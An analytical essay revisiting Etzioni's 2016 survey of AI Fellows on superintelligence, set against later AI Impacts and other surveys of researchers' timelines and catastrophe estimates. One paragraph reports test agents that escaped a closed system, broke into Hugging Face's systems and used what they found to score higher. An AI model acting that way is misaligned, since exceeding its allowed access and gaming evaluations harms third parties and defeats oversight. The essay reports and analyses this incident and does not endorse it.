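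The warning sign Etzioni cared about most, AI deciding for itself what to learn and how, is the hardest to detect. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up sharply, partly because AI was getting better at helping to build its successors. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that he called for a slower pace as a result. Two months later Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, said that coming models could automate AI research, in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both men run AI projects and may overrate them, and an AI that helps with research isn't necessarily choosing what to learn or how. Still, people are doing less of the work of developing AI themselves than they were in 2020.

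So one of Etzioni's warning signs, which he called canaries, has appeared, and at least two others have partly appeared. He never said how many had to appear before people should start work, or how to respond to one that had only partly appeared. Nor does anyone know how much time is left. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes the danger very seriously, thinks it could arrive in one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Ten years might be ample time to develop an off-switch, but little could be done in one.

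### "Power tools, but still tools"

Etzioni has not taken any of this as a sign that machines are about to take over. At an event in early 2026, he discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of just describing how to do them. He rejected the claim by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species. "These are still tools," he said, according to GeekWire. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf." He complained that an agent could save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

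Etzioni did worry about other dangers from AI. He called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare" because the agents had access to private information and were reading text that anyone could have planted. He also feared that thousands of agents might flood local elections with fake media. Both dangers come from people misusing tools or failing to secure them, which fits his view that intelligence and autonomy are different things.

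An incident that July is harder to reconcile with that view. OpenAI was testing a swarm of agents on hacking problems inside a closed system. The agents got out onto the internet, guessed that the company Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its systems, where they found information that helped them score higher. Etzioni could still call the agents tools, since none of this requires a will of their own. But they pursued their assigned goal in a way their makers had not intended, which is much closer to what Dafoe and Russell had feared than to the malevolent machines Etzioni had been arguing against. The break-in was far from a threat to humanity, and the agents were nowhere near superintelligent.

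### The benefits of AI

Etzioni also complained in his 2016 article that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. He told Stanford HAI that crashes kill about 40,000 people a year on American highways, and that there is a moral imperative to introduce a technology that can reduce that number.

Dafoe and Russell replied that the charge was untrue of Bostrom, who looked forward to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" if people could keep AI under control. They also thought the argument made no sense. Nuclear engineers who study meltdowns have not forgotten that power stations produce electricity, and the prospect of cheap electricity is no reason to stop studying meltdowns. If anything, large benefits make safety work more valuable, because an accident could also deprive people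 of those benefits.

The reply works because Dafoe and Russell were asking for research, which would not have delayed self-driving cars. It is weaker when used to defend proposals to slow AI down or ban parts of it, as some people now want. An engineer who wants to close the power station has to count the lost electricity. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, written in response to a call for an international ban, argues that holding AI back could deny people the vaccines that might protect them from an engineered virus. That loss would be real, and how much it should count depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Amodei tried to weigh both in September 2026, writing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits but that "building it too fast is reckless".

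### What Etzioni could have claimed

The Fellows' answers don't support any of these arguments, good or bad. Etzioni didn't ask them whether early work would be useful, whether a warning would come in time or whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Most of them may have agreed with him on all three points.

Etzioni could have claimed that few of the Fellows who replied thought arrival within 25 years was the best answer, since only six of the 80 chose it. That was worth telling people in 2016, when he told GeekWire he wanted to reassure them that Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was not "around the corner". The Fellows who replied mostly agreed with him on that narrow point.

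## What researchers said when asked about dates and dangers separately

In four surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers separately when machines will outdo people and how that is likely to turn out, two questions that Etzioni merged. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Their combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the median respondent saw a 5% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). When AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2042.

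In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", leaving aside jobs such as jury service that require a human. This is a more capable machine than in the Müller–Bostrom poll, where HLMI only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. It still might not be superintelligent as Etzioni defined the term for the Fellows, because a machine could be slightly better than people at everything without being "much smarter" than the best of them.

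### Four waves of researchers

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Dafoe helped with the 2016 survey, which went to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two surveys. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Adding them seems to have made little difference, since researchers from the new venues gave similar answers.

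AI Impacts published the most recent results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were already more than 18 months old. Its website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be an error, because its own 2023 survey was larger. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers who ran the survey think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its participants.

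The 10% response rate is much lower than Etzioni's 41%, so non-response is a greater concern here. The respondents are also a different generation from the Fellows; in 2023 they had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was, which is some reason to doubt that the Fellows were calm merely because they were senior.

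### How much the wording moved the dates

In 2023, the researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024, the predicted gap was 56 years. These dates, shown in the last two columns of the table, should be nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they offer several guesses in the 2024 preprint of their paper. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the difficulties. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation"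 but not when they read "task". Some may have estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were instructed to consider only whether automation was feasible.

Another guess is that the 69-year gap comes partly from a difference in the instructions. AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when they dated HLMI, but not when they dated the automation of all occupations. Etzioni's question also lacked this condition. If its absence explains even a small part of the gap, it could have moved some Fellows' answers across his 25-year line.

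AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would exist after a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second's. Etzioni's foreseeable horizon ended at 25 years, so the 50% point fell within it under the first form of the question and well beyond it under the second.

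AI Impacts has found the same effect in every survey it has checked for it, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form of question is more accurate. Etzioni's question is closer to the second form, because he set the periods and the Fellows chose among them. If the effect also applies to multiple-choice questions, it would have made the Fellows' answers later.

Even the dates in the table depend partly on choices made after the replies came in. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. In 2016, for example, the median answers gave a 50% chance of automating all labor by 2116, while the combined curve reaches 50% by 2136.

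I would therefore not put much weight on 2042 or any other single year in the table. The change over time is more reliable because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same. Among only the people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 was far too large to be chance.

### How likely researchers thought a catastrophe was

In 2016, the same year the Fellows were surveyed, AI Impacts asked researchers about danger, using much the same question as Müller and Bostrom about the long-run effects of HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, gives median answers of 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad".

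The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was still 5% in 2022 and 2023, though the median for "extremely good" had halved to 10%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Etzioni's headline doesn't describe these researchers, who expect AI to turn out well but also think it might kill everyone.

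AI Impacts then asked about extinction more directly, wording the question differently for different people. The broadest version was about future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A narrower version covered only cases where this happened because people could not control advanced AI. The narrower disaster can't be more likely than the broader one, but 51% of the people who got the narrow question gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broad one. The gap could be chance, but the narrow question should have produced visibly lower numbers, so these probabilities are probably closer to expressions of unease than to calculations.

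Researchers were more uneasy by December 2024. The median answer to the broad question had doubled from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio, and the mean was 18%. Across all three versions of the question, about half the researchers gave at least 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

Press coverage of these numbers has sometimes been no more careful than Etzioni's headline. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey all made some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was a median, so half of the researchers gave that figure or less, and the question covered any extremely bad outcome, with extinction as an example.

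Many of the other results fit Etzioni's view. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues cite, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up.

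All of this is consistent with a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe. A researcher can worry mostly about deepfakes, which already exist, and still think extinction is a real possibility. But it suggests that Dafoe and Russell's title, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, would have been a poor summary of the field if "we" had meant AI researchers in general.

### Russell's argument, put to other researchers

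AI Impacts also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This worry motivated the rebuttal.

In 2023, 41% of respondents said the argument pointed to a very important problem, and another 13% said the problem was among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Respondents rated the problem more important, more urgent and more difficult than respondents in 2016 had.

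However, respondents did not generally think the problem Russell describes was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Researchers with that combination of views agree with Russell about the problem but are closer to Etzioni about the timetable. Their views are slightly hard to reconcile with another result from the same survey, in which 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Perhaps they wanted more work on other safety problems, or thought this problem needed more attention but did not justify dropping their own work.

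### Whether late dates go with low concern

Etzioni's conclusion depended on the assumption that researchers who expected superintelligence to arrive late had little concern about it. One way to test this is to work out how the 2023 respondents would have answered his survey.

They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They also gave a median 10% chance that AI "vastly better than humans across all professions" would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. That is roughly what the Fellows' question meant by superintelligence. Joining the points with straight lines, as in the calculation for TOP100, gives these results:

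| HLMI arrives | Chance of this | Average chance that vastly better AI follows by early 2041 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 2027–2039 | 24% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 2039–2041 | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **38%** | | **8.7%** |

The calculation has the same weaknesses as before, mainly that it treats separate medians as one person's beliefs, but only a very large error would matter. Someone who gave superintelligence about a 9% chance by 2041 would have ticked "more than 25 years" or "never", as 74 of the 80 Fellows did. Etzioni would have counted that person as seeing no threat, yet the 2023 respondents typically gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

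The 2016 survey supports the same point with less calculation. Its respondents did not expect HLMI, which comes before superintelligence, until 2061, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%.

Respondents answered the question about outcomes on the assumption that HLMI would exist, so a researcher who expected it in three hundred years could give extinction a 5% chance without being worried about it. AI Impacts left that assumption out of its direct questions about extinction, and the answers were much the same. But two of those questions set no time limit and the third covered the next 100 years, so the answers don't show how much researchers who expect HLMI late worry now.

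Comparing the surveys over time gives a mixed picture of how dates and concern move together.

| Period | 50% date for HLMI | A measure of concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | Share wanting more priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% |

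On this measure, concern fell in 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for a year and researchers suddenly expected HLMI 13 years sooner. If dates drove concern, it should have jumped. In the six years before that, researchers had become much more supportive of safety research while their dates hardly changed. Only the last row fits the idea that people worry more as the date gets closer.

The surveys had different respondents and measured concern differently, so the table can't rule out a link within individuals. The people who gave the latest dates in any one survey may also have been the least worried. The individual answers to the 2023 survey would allow a proper test, comparing each person's date with the chance that person gave to disaster. Of its 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave a date for HLMI and about 2,704 answered the question about outcomes, so at least 1,640 must have done both. I would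 expect some connection, since a person who thinks the whole idea is silly will probably give a late date and a low risk, but it would have to be very strong to support Etzioni's inference.

### Experts who still expect slow progress

Some forecasts are still late, such as the 2098 date for every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, has also found that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio.

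For some forecasts, the institute asked what panelists would say in future, not what would happen. For example, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say by 2030 that AI had come closest to a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario and later corrected it, according to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

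The panel was cautious about progress but still expected serious harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, gave 70%. Such an event would fall far short of extinction and would not require HLMI. These forecasts are evidence that people can expect less progress than the AI companies do and still worry about AI, a weaker point than Dafoe and Russell's.

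### The Fellows' answers ten years later

The period covered by the first option on Etzioni's form ended in March 2026. None of the 80 Fellows had chosen that option, and there is no good evidence that any machine by then or since has been much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, let alone in general wisdom and social skills.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and 5.9%, or about six people, said that superintelligence already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. That is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's "practically every field", and it does not mention wisdom. In the same poll, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence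 (AGI) exists, but Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. HLMI is much harder to achieve, so a researcher could say that AGI exists and still expect HLMI in the 2040s.

The people most frightened of superintelligence also talk about it as something still to come. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes two of them, neither of whom would gain anything by denying that it was already here. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

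The Fellows were right about the first ten years, but the question was not hard. Russell, who was worried, gave an answer that has so far proved as accurate as those of his calmest colleagues.

The six Fellows who chose "10–25 years" will be wrong if superintelligence has not arrived by March 2041. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" would be wrong if it arrived before then. The 20 who said "never" would be wrong if it arrived at any time, but no event could prove them right.

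Researchers seem to have moved away from the Fellows' most popular answer, that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Only 12.7% of researchers in the 2026 Cybernews poll thought so, compared with 67.5% of the Fellows, and 20.6% of those in the Cybernews poll expected it in six to ten years. The samples and definitions differ, and the 25-year mark moved from 2041 to 2051, so some of the 2026 respondents may expect the same dates the Fellows did. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large drop to those differences alone. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% of those polled said superintelligence would take a technological breakthrough, so the drop does not mean that researchers think the problem is nearly solved.

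### What the moving dates do to the foreseeable horizon

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away, beyond Etzioni's 25-year horizon. The forecast had fallen to 24 years by 2023, just inside that horizon, and to 18 by the end of 2024. Anyone who accepted his cutoff should by then have been planning for HLMI. The same did not follow for superintelligence, because researchers in 2023 thought it could quite possibly arrive decades after HLMI.

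The same figures are good evidence for his view that nobody can predict that far ahead. Researchers' median date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 18 years over the next two and a half years. The forecasts also didn't all move in the same direction. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of the 18 narrower achievements in AI Impacts' 2016 survey to come later than the 2016 respondents had.

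But if forecasts at that range are so unreliable, "more than 25 years" is a poor reason to feel safe. Someone who relied on the 2016 median would have expected HLMI in 45 years. Eight years later the estimate was 18 years, so the expected warning had shrunk by 27 years.
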